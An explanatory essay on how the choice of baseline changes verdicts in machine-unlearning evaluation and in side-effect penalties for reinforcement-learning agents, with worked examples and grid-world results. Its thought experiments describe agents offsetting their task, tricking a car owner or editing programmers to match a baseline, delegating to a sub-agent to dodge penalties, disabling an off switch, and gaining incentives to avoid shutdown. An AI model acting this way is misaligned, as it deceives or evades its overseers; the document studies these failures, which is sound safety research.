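# Choosing the baseline when measuring what a model has forgotten or avoided

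## What a baseline is and why the verdict depends on it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model to remove the influence of selected training data. Requests for it arise from privacy law, copyright disputes and safety policy. A related problem in the design of artificial agents is avoiding side effects, which means finishing a task without disrupting the agent's surroundings. Researchers in both fields judge success by comparison. They call something "forgotten" when a model's behaviour has moved far enough from that of one reference model, or close enough to that of another. They call side effects "avoided" when the agent's surroundings end up close enough to some reference state.

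The baseline, or reference, is the model or state used for comparison. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference from the baseline into a number. Changing either one can turn a success into a failure, even when the model or agent being evaluated stays the same.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explicitly splits the penalty for an agent's side effects into a baseline and a deviation measure, and notes that a designer can choose the two separately. Earlier penalties had produced bad behaviour, and the paper uses the split to trace some of it to the baseline and some to the deviation measure. The split also applies to unlearning, where the baseline is a model instead of a state.

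### Penalising an agent's side effects

An agent acts in steps. At each step it receives the current state of its environment, takes an action and collects a reward, a number that the designer has tied to the task. One of the examples in Krakovna and colleagues is an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. The reward pays for speed and contains no term for vases, so the agent walks into it. A designer could list everything the agent must leave intact, but that takes a great deal of human work and is unlikely to scale to complex environments. The alternative is a general penalty for disruption. At time t the agent then receives

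r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The baseline state is s′ₜ₊₁, d is the deviation measure, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Going round the vase takes only a little longer, so a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A ban on all irreversible changes would prevent the agent from making the omelette, however large the reward.

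The baseline state can be the agent's starting state or one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. No choice of baseline can make up for a poor deviation measure. In a simulated world called Box, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. Suppose the deviation measure d depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It can't after either push, because even if it pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both pushes receive the maximum penalty of 1, so the penalty doesn't favor the longer route. Krakovna and colleagues found this failure under every baseline they tried. They removed it by instead measuring the average loss in the agent's ability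 to reach any state, which is larger when the box is in a corner.

### The models in an unlearning comparison

In unlearning, the forget set is the part of the training data whose influence someone wants removed, and the retain set is the rest. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the word "unlearning" should apply only where someone can specify the forget set precisely. A request to make a model forget harmful behaviour doesn't specify which documents to exclude, so there is no definite answer to what training without them would have produced.

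The original model is trained on all the training data. An unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model, typically through a short further round of training. The retrained model is trained from scratch with the original training procedure, but only on the retain set. It is the reference for exact unlearning, which requires a method to produce the same probability distribution over models as retraining would. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute because it means repeating the whole training run.

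Two other models were also never trained on the forget set, and they are easy to confuse. The untrained model has random weights. The pre-exposure checkpoint is a version of the model saved before the forget set entered its training. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers routinely save checkpoints, partly for experiments and partly so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A late checkpoint may write fluent English and have a great deal of general knowledge. The untrained model hasn't learned grammar, arithmetic or anything else, so a comparison with it cannot isolate what the forget set contributed.

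The checkpoint has a milder form of the same defect. It lacks the forget set, but it also lacks whatever the model later learned from the retain set. A developer therefore cannot simply release the checkpoint in place of an unlearned model. The missing training also complicates the checkpoint's use as a baseline, because if the unlearned model scores higher, the difference may come from the forget set or from legitimate later training. Yoon and colleagues accept the strongest checkpoint from before exposure as a substitute when retraining is infeasible, provided that researchers state what it does and does not approximate.

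### Two measures of difference between predictions

Many deviation measures for language models start from probabilities. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The negative log-likelihood of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability under the model. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.80 gives 0.22, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and certainty gives 0. For a longer text, the values for each token are added together. If the total for the forget set rises after unlearning, the model now gives that text a lower probability.

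Negative log-likelihood looks only at the answer that occurred. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions P and Q over the possible answers x:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average extra negative log-likelihood from predicting with Q instead of P when outcomes follow P. It is never negative, is zero only when the distributions are identical, and generally changes if you swap P and Q.

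A hypothetical example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose a retrained model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05 to the four options of a question, where the first option is correct, and an unlearned model assigns 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Both give the correct answer a negative log-likelihood of 0.92, so they match on that measure. But the retrained model nearly rules out two options that the unlearned model does not, and KL divergence reflects this difference. The divergence of the unlearned model's distribution from the retrained model's is 0.32, or 0.37 with the roles reversed.

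Some unlearning methods use the baseline in training, so the choice of baseline affects the model as well as how it is judged. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines the ideal goal as a small KL divergence from the retrained model's predictions on the forget set. The retrained model is unavailable in practice, so the method substitutes the original model's average predictions on inputs it never trained on. Another method, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate an untrained, randomly initialised network on the forget set. In *RULER* (2026), a study of how to verify unlearning, an adaptation of Bad Teacher passed the output checks at all three forget-set sizes. Rezaei and colleagues use the pre-exposure checkpoint. They train it briefly on the forget set, record how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original model's weights.

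### A quiz with invented numbers

Suppose the forget set is a collection of articles about a minor historical figure, and a quiz on those articles offers four answers to each question. The scores here are invented. The original model gets 80% right and the unlearned model 26%. The retrained model gets 45%, because the retain set covers the same period and places, which makes some wrong answers implausible. The untrained model guesses and gets 25%. The last column of the table shows what happens if a gentler method leaves the unlearned model at 45% instead.

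| Baseline | Its score | Unlearned model at 26% | Unlearned model at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 54 points lower | 35 points lower |
| Untrained model | 25% | 1 point higher | 20 points higher |
| Retrained model | 45% | 19 points lower | no difference |

A score of 26% is far below the original model's and almost no better than guesswork, so the method looks successful when compared with either the original or the untrained model. But it is also 19 points below the retrained model's score, which means the method has suppressed answers that a model could have worked out without the articles. At 45%, the verdicts reverse. The drop from the original model is about a third smaller, and the 20 points above guesswork look like knowledge that the method failed to remove. But the score matches the retrained model's, which is the best possible result by that baseline.

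The comparisons disagree because they measure different things. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) explain in *Erased, but Not Gone* that comparison with the original model shows how much the model has changed, while comparison with retrained models shows whether the change is consistent with forgetting the designated data. Comparison with the untrained model shows how much knowledge is left, whatever its source, so knowledge from the retain set counts as residue just as much as knowledge from the forget set.

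That makes the untrained model a risky target. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that unlearning can, in a sense, be effective by removing so much that the model produces nothing useful. Yong and colleagues measured a case close to this in image classifiers. A method called UNSIR reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but it also reduced accuracy on the retain set from 98% to 28%.

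One can object that the retrained model is also the wrong standard. Whoever asked for the articles to be removed may be unhappy with a model that still answers 45% of the questions, and Yoon and colleagues concede that a retrained model can repeat information that also appears elsewhere in the retain set. They reply that a demand that a model say nothing about a subject is a demand about outputs, which needs its own name and test. This seems right about which comparison fits a given claim, but it leaves open which claim the person making the request cares about.

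### The same effect in measured scores

The baseline can alter a headline figure even when everyone agrees on the raw scores. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score. Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

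(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

By this formula, about two thirds of the capability remains. The formula makes sense for a test where random guessing usually scores above zero, but it treats the guessing score as the floor. In the invented quiz, it would give the unlearned model, at 26%, 2% of the original capability. With the retrained model's 45% as the floor, the same calculation gives minus 54%, which shows that the unlearning overshot.

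The score expected from random guessing is often a poor estimate of what a model without the data would score. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on a public four-choice test of biology knowledge that could bear on weapons, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the text their filters had flagged, and compared them with models that had been trained on everything and had then undergone suppression. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the suppressed models scored slightly lower than the models trained without the flagged text. They scored higher than those models when the test scored each answer separately, without showing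 the model the options. O'Brien and colleagues wanted as little hazardous knowledge as possible, so they considered a lower score better. Someone who wanted to reproduce the effect of never having had the text would conclude from the lower multiple-choice scores that suppression had gone too far.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) ran the closest measured counterpart to the quiz in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They took models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 of which formed the forget set. They fine-tuned reference models on only the other 900. On two standard question collections, the original models answered 95 to 100% of the forget questions correctly, and the reference models still answered 77 to 85%. An unlearning method therefore had to remove only about 20 points to match the reference. At the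 highest of three learning rates, which set how strongly each training step changes the model, most of the six methods fell far below the reference score and also damaged performance on the retain set. For one model and question collection, ranking the methods at that learning rate by lowest forget score was the exact reverse of ranking them by closeness to the reference model's scores. *FaLW* (2026) documents a similar overshoot in SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most involved in the forget set. The unlearned models consistently gave lower probabilities on the forget set than retrained models did.

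A low score can be the right result rather than an overshoot. When Yong and colleagues removed a whole class from image classifiers, the retrained model scored 0% on that class because nothing in its training had taught it to use the label. With ten classes, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The retrained model therefore scores below the untrained one, the opposite of the order in the quiz, and an unlearned model at chance level would still score about ten points too high.

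Khan and colleagues also held the baseline fixed and varied the deviation measure. Of their 234 unlearned models, 170 kept an accuracy of at least 70% on the retain set. Among those 170, 78% had quiz scores closer to the retrained reference model's than the original model's had been, but 94% had activations (the numbers a network computes internally while processing a question) that were farther away. Unlearning had thus moved most of these models towards the reference model in their scores but not in their internal processing. Greater distance in activations does not prove that a model still stores the forgotten answers, and this distance tends to grow with the size of any edit, whatever the edit removes.

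## Thought experiments about penalising an agent's side effects

The choice of baseline hardly matters in a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, because the room's starting state is the same as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The arguments about baselines therefore come from imagined settings that change by themselves, such as a restaurant with a conveyor belt or a road with a pedestrian on it.

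The agent's penalty at each step is βd, the weighted deviation from the baseline state s′. Krakovna and colleagues consider three candidates for s′. Two of them rely on a "no-op", an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

| Baseline | State used at step t | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The environment when the agent began |
| Inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The environment now if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start |
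| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The environment now if the agent had acted as it did until step t − 1 and then taken the no-op |

The number in brackets marks the point at which the imagined inaction begins.

In an earlier definition, from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world with one in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on, rather than one in which the AI is idle. Their agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is its goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ is a weight. They cap u but not R, so a large enough penalty outweighs any gain on the task. To give "never switched on" a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty then depends on how much the likely futures differ between the signal getting through and being blocked.

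An idle robot, unlike an absent one, may block a doorway or change how people behave because they know it is there. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that later work on no-ops departs from Armstrong and Levinstein on this point. Armstrong and Levinstein would put the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running and only its decisions make a difference.

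### The sushi belt

The simplest baseline is the world's starting state, and it works well when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant to show what goes wrong when other things also change the world. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way.

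The sushi was uneaten at the start. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent cannot bring it back, so the environment has moved irreversibly away from the baseline. The agent can prevent that change and its penalty by taking the customer's lunch off the belt. This takes no extra steps, so even a small penalty is enough to make the agent do it. This is interference, in which the agent tries to stay near the baseline by preventing a change it would not have caused.

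The inaction baseline removes this problem. The customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline includes the eaten sushi and the agent receives no penalty for it. The deviation measure also matters, since *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports interference under the starting-state baseline with two measures but not with a third.

### The vase on a belt

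The inaction baseline fails when the task is to change what would otherwise happen. In another environment from Krakovna and colleagues, a belt is carrying a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it alone. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for deviating from it as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

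To see how strong the incentive is, suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the vase will break at step 6 if nobody touches it. The agent takes it off the belt at step 4 and collects a single reward of 20. The weighted penalty, βd, is 1 for every step at which the vase's position or condition differs from the baseline.

If the agent leaves the vase off the belt, the vase differs from the baseline at all 17 steps from 4 to 20, so the agent's total is 20 − 17 = 3. If it puts the vase back at step 5 and the vase breaks at step 7, the difference lasts only for steps 4, 5 and 6, because from step 7 onwards the vase is broken in the baseline too. The agent's total is then 20 − 3 = 17, so it earns 14 points more by letting the vase break.

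A smaller β doesn't help. At a tenth of the penalty, leaving the vase safe earns 18.3 and putting it back earns 19.7. Putting it back earns more for every β above zero, because leaving the vase safe incurs the penalty for 14 more steps. A larger β makes things worse. At 1.5 points per step, leaving the vase safe earns −5.5, which is less than the agent would get for doing nothing.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back by comparing each step with the result of standing still (the no-op) from the current state. At step 4, standing still would have left the vase on the belt, so the agent receives a penalty of 1. At step 5, the vase is already safe and the agent stands still, so its state matches the baseline and the penalty is 0. The same holds for the rest of the episode. Putting the vase back would differ from standing still and add another point to the penalty.

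| What the agent does | Reward | Total with inaction baseline | Total with stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it | 20 | 3 | 19 |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back | 20 | 17 | 18 |

The agent now receives a single penalty for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it after collecting the reward.

Offsetting can involve people as well as vases. *Low impact*, an Arbital article, imagines an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep annual world death statistics where they would have been without the cure. It also imagines an AI that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* gives a milder example, in which an agent's task is to paint a car pink. The owner would normally notice and tell other people, which would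 change many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. An agent penalised for departing from the inaction baseline therefore has a reason to trick the owner into not noticing.

### Delayed effects

In the numerical example, the agent that put the vase back on the belt received a one-point penalty at step 5 for moving it, but no penalty at step 7, when the vase broke. The vase would have broken at step 7 even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the stepwise baseline included the breakage. An agent could put any number of vases on the belt and be penalised only for moving them.

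Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts, which compare two futures rather than two states at the same moment. One future starts from the current state and the other from the stepwise baseline state, and the agent does nothing from then on in both. At step 5 of the example, the vase is back on the belt in the current state, and two steps later in that rollout it is broken. It stays intact in the baseline rollout, where it starts off the belt. The agent is therefore penalised for the breakage when it puts the vase down.

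To turn this into a number, let V(s) be the value of a state s by some standard, such as 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The rollout value of s is a weighted average of V over the whole future:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ·V(I(s)) + γ²·V(I(I(s))) + …]

Here I(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.9, the rollout value is 1 if the vase stays off the belt, because it remains intact for ever. If the agent has just put the vase back on the belt, it is intact now and at the next step and broken after that, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The penalty for step 5 includes the difference of 0.81.

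The full penalty adds up such differences over many standards of value. Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise baseline, compare the two futures at a single later step. This is simpler to compute, but it leaves out any effect that arrives after that step.

### When the agent should undo its own work

Rollouts penalise the agent when it acts for harm that the action will cause later, but they give it no reason to prevent that harm after the penalty. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) treats this as a fundamental problem with the stepwise baseline.

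Her simplest case is an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. In the version that Lindner and colleagues discuss, wind will come through the open door and knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent is penalised for it then. One step later, the stepwise baseline includes both the open door and the vase's eventual fall. Closing the door would save the vase, but the agent would get no credit for it, because the deviation is never negative and so cannot cancel an earlier penalty. If the measure counts every change and not only losses, closing the door adds a further penalty. Closing the door is offsetting in the same sense as putting the vase back on the belt, but here it is what the owner of the house would want.

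The same structure can lead an agent to kill someone. Vika describes an agent driving along a straight road. It accelerates at the start, and after that the car keeps rolling at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Ahead there is a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road. The rollout predicts the collision as soon as the agent accelerates, so the agent is penalised for it then, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is rolling, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while stopping probably would. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake.

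*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* adds the case of an agent that has almost finished building a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start operating, and it will release dangerous radiation unless the agent adds the missing safety features. The stepwise baseline is what would happen if the agent stopped work now, which includes the release, so adding the safety features counts as a deviation. This baseline also gives an agent no reason to fix a hazard that it created by mistake and discovered only afterwards.

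A commenter on Vika's post asked whether an impact measure should also judge how good or bad the baseline is, since the default is sometimes a disaster. Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Specifying what *should* happen usually takes human input for each environment, which these methods are designed to avoid. This is a fair defence of the inaction baseline but a weaker one of the stepwise baseline, because the agent did cause the car to be moving with a pedestrian in front of it. The stepwise baseline restarts the comparison at every step, so it filters out the effects of the agent's own past actions along with everyone else's.

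Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase intact is the purpose of the task. Neither baseline accounts for this difference. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both actions, while the stepwise baseline encourages it to undo neither. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows the agent to undo the door opening but prevents it from undoing the rescue.

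### Doing nothing at the wheel

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. This is usually true for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing. The stepwise baseline is the most vulnerable to this problem because at every step it compares the agent's action with letting go of the wheel. The inaction baseline can fail in the same way if the car was already moving when the agent took over.

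A discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a problem with the stepwise baseline, called the "winding road" problem. On a road with many bends, each turn of the wheel prevents a crash that the rollout would otherwise contain. Each turn therefore counts as a large deviation from the baseline, and the agent can be penalised repeatedly just for staying in its lane. The post itself describes another weakness of this baseline. An agent can build a second agent to do the work and then take only no-ops, so a penalty computed without rollouts falls to zero.

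Counting only losses does not fix a baseline in which the car crashes, because careless driving would then receive little or no penalty. Steering round a bend would receive no penalty, since it leaves the world better off than a crash does, but scraping a parked car would also receive little or none, for the same reason.

Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a policy that experts have designed to be safe. For a car, this might mean slowing down and pulling over. They concede that writing such a policy is time-consuming and not always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using these penalties there.

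The no-op remains in use where inaction is easier to define. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with underwriting the actions of software agents, counts an action as having side effects if it changes the probabilities for a designated part of the outside world, such as a ledger or a database, compared with a no-op. The agent must also be unable to reverse the change freely, immediately and by itself, within time and cost limits set by a contract. Sending an email or making a payment qualifies, while internal reasoning does not. The contract may also specify the no-op. This is sensible for payments, where "don't pay" has a clear meaning, but the parties must still work out what the no-op is for an agent in the middle of a task that someone depends on.

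### Chaotic surroundings

Some environments are so sensitive that any action changes almost everything. The weather is the standard example. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes an AI that must cool a data centre. It can run the cooling normally or cause a new ice age, which would be more efficient. Either way, every air molecule on Earth ends up in a different place than if the AI had done nothing.

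Suppose the task is worth 10 points and the deviation is 100 for every action except the no-op. With β = 1, the penalty for any action exceeds the task's reward, so the agent does nothing. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 5 and the agent does the task, but the penalty for causing the ice age is also 5, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer ordinary cooling. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which a weight large enough to matter prevents normal operation and one small enough to allow it may also allow real damage. The stepwise baseline has this problem as much as the inaction baseline, because a single action is enough to disturb the weather.

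Armstrong and Levinstein respond by changing what the penalty measures. They describe the world through a very large number of coarse variables, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They then compare probabilities instead of outcomes. If V is one possible set of values for all those variables, X is the event that the AI is switched on and ¬X the event that it is not, one version of the penalty is

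R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but they argue that it shouldn't count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close. If the AI cannot foresee the effect of the apricots, the probability of Alice's victory is about the same with and without the AI, and the penalty stays small.

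This makes the penalty depend on how well the AI can predict. For an AI that knows exactly how each breakfast will affect the vote, the two probabilities might be 1 and 0, and the same bowl of apricots would carry the maximum penalty. Lindner and colleagues argue that limiting an agent's foresight would not solve this, because the agent needs foresight to avoid side effects. They add that using coarse variables doesn't make the environment less sensitive, since the disturbance can still affect something as coarse as the day's weather. They also say that an advanced agent may form its own, finer description of the world.

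Coarse variables can also hide important side effects. In another test case, the AI keeps the data centre cool by steering hurricanes into industrial countries, which then emit less greenhouse gas. The total number of hurricanes stays the same, so a penalty based on changes in that total would be zero.

*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* questions whether the AI should be free to serve whichever breakfast it likes, because an agent allowed to tip many close decisions could have too much influence on the world. This seems right for an agent that can foresee the results. The concern is weaker for one that can't, since its effects would not all push in the same direction.

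### Paying for the finished task

Vika's own answer to the door problem is to go back to the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and use the task reward to stop the agent from undoing the task. The designer rewards the agent at every step for which the vase is safe, instead of once when the agent takes it off the belt. The reasoning is that a designer can reasonably be expected to say what the task is, but not to list everything the agent must not do.

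If the agent in the 20-step example receives 2 points for each step at which the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward of 20, it no longer puts the vase back. Leaving the vase off the belt from step 4 to step 20 earns 34 points and incurs a penalty of 17, for a total of 17. Putting it back at step 5 earns 2 points and incurs a penalty of 3, for a total of −1. The agent still closes the door on the way to the shop, because an open door is a continuing deviation from the baseline and earns no reward. The reward per step has to exceed the penalty per step. At 1 point per step the two would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to rescue the vase.

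Where such a reward isn't practical, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. After the rescue at step 4, "doing nothing" would mean doing nothing from that point on, with the vase already safe. Opening a door earns no reward, so it doesn't restart the baseline, and the agent still has a reason to close it. This only works if rewards are rare and mark real progress on the task. If the designer also gave the agent a small reward for each step towards the shop, the baseline would restart with the door open. The method also needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, to catch delayed effects.

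Returning to the inaction baseline makes standard reinforcement-learning methods harder to apply. These methods are easiest to use when the agent can compute its reward from the states immediately before and after its action. The stepwise baseline allows this, but the inaction baseline requires the agent to know how many steps have passed since the start. Vika proposes either drawing one state at random from the imagined inactive future and using it throughout, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's planned course with inaction. The second option requires a complete model of the environment, while inaction rollouts require only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

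Lindner and colleagues make three objections to rewarding the agent at every step that the task stays complete. One is that the finished state may have harmful side effects, and a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be high enough to make it accept them. In the example, the agent gains a net 1 point per step, so it would still carry out the rescue if this caused further damage worth up to 1 point per step. This objection is partly about choosing the sizes of the reward and penalty well, and it applies to any penalty that the agent can trade against a reward.

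Many tasks, such as controlling traffic or tending a garden, also have no finished state to reward. The agent instead collects rewards at various times. The proposal doesn't help much with these tasks. Restarting the baseline doesn't help much either, because the rewards may come too often.

The remaining objection is that rewarding an agent at every step the vase is safe gives it a reason to keep itself running. If someone switched it off at step 10 and the rewards stopped, it would lose the last ten, whereas with a single reward at step 4 it would lose nothing. This is the most serious of the three objections because the proposal itself creates the incentive, and a larger reward for the finished task makes that incentive stronger. A designer could reduce it by continuing to credit the agent after a shutdown, but would then have to define the reward for an agent that is no longer running.

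### No agent, or a human in its place

All of these proposals use the baseline to restrain an agent while it acts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar comparison to judge how well an agent has done. Its baseline is the value, by the designer's own preferences, of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and any lower value counts as detrimental. This baseline resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's world in which the AI stays off, and it includes whatever people would have done for themselves.

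A small grid world in the paper shows how much that can matter. Past human activity has left the world in a fairly good state, and further activity would tend to improve it. With Marklund and colleagues' parameters, the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 is what the starting state would be worth if it lasted for ever, and 3.7 comes from the improvements people would still make. An agent that achieved a value of 6 would therefore look beneficial compared with a frozen starting state, but harmful compared with a world without the agent.

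An agent can fall below the baseline without causing a catastrophe, as a robot does when it knocks over one vase. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a lower reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which is 0 in the grid world. They measure the severity of a failure by dividing the agent's shortfall from the baseline by the distance between the two points. For the agent at 6, that is 1.8 out of 7.8, or about 23%.

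They compare their baseline with the no-op baselines of the side-effects literature and a closely related one that Kosoy proposed in 2021. Kosoy considers an agent that can hand control to a human at any step, and uses an agent that always does so as the baseline. In the motorway example, the three baselines describe different situations. With a no-op, nobody is steering. If nobody had deployed the agent, its usual driver might be driving the car, or it might still be in the garage. If the agent always delegates, a human is driving this car now, so ordinary steering on a winding road no longer counts as a departure from the baseline.

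Delegation is a better reference for continuous control, provided that the human is competent and has time to react. It also brings the human's errors into the baseline, so an agent could break as many vases as its owner would have and still meet the standard. Both Kosoy's baseline and that of Marklund and colleagues measure value, so they require knowing what people prefer, whereas penalties for side effects were meant to work without a full account of those preferences.

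## Experiments with simulated agents under different baselines

The thought experiments are predictions about how an agent that is very good at maximising its reward would behave. Krakovna and colleagues tested those predictions on agents that learn by trial and error in small grid worlds, including the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt and the box that blocks a path. They combined each of the three baselines with three deviation measures.

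### Three deviation measures

Two of the measures depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, reachability depends only on the chance of ever getting from x to y.

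Unreachability is the difficulty of getting from the current state sₜ to the baseline state s′ₜ:

d_UR = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability, compared with the baseline, over all states s in the set S:

d_RR = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Attainable utility is about goals instead of states. If V_r(s) is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from state s with r as its reward function, the measure is the average change in V_r over a set 𝓡 of reward functions:

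d_AU = (1/|𝓡|) · Σᵣ |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|

A room with two vases shows why the averaging matters. It has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach two of the four states, so its relative reachability penalty without discounting is 0.5. Breaking both vases puts three states out of reach and raises the penalty to 0.75. The unreachability penalty, which measures only whether the agent can return to the starting state, is 1 in both cases, so breaking the second vase adds no further penalty.

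As defined here, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains. Either rule can be used with either measure, and Krakovna and colleagues tested both rules. With the stepwise baseline, they applied the measures to inaction rollouts.

### Results in the grid worlds

The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for every action in every state and corrects it after each step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It acted at random at first, explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, and then stopped exploring. A perfect simulator computed what would happen if the agent did nothing.

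Each world also had a hidden score for what the designer really wanted, scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. For every penalty in every world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A real designer has no hidden score to tune on, so this procedure makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice. It also makes a score of 0 stronger evidence against a penalty, because none of the eight weights produced safe behaviour.

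| World | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Safe | Safe |
| Vase | Unreachability, discounted | Safe | Puts vase back | Safe |
| Vase | Unreachability, undiscounted | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Safe | Safe | Safe |
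| Vase | Relative reachability, all other versions | Safe | Puts vase back | Safe |
| Vase | Attainable utility, losses only | Safe | Mixed | Safe |
| Vase | Attainable utility, all changes | Safe | Puts vase back | Safe |
| Box | Unreachability | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Off switch | Unreachability | Safe | Safe | Not run |
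| Off switch | Relative reachability, attainable utility, losses only | Safe | Disables switch | Not run |
| Off switch | Relative reachability, attainable utility, all changes | Safe | Safe | Not run |

In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually happened to leave the dish alone. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting-state baseline made the agent less safe, reducing its score to 0. With the other two baselines, the agent scored close to 1 under every measure.

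Unreachability also passed with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. The agent can never return to the starting state in this world, so the penalty is always at its maximum of 1. A constant penalty gives the agent no reason to take the sushi, but also no reason to avoid any other damage.

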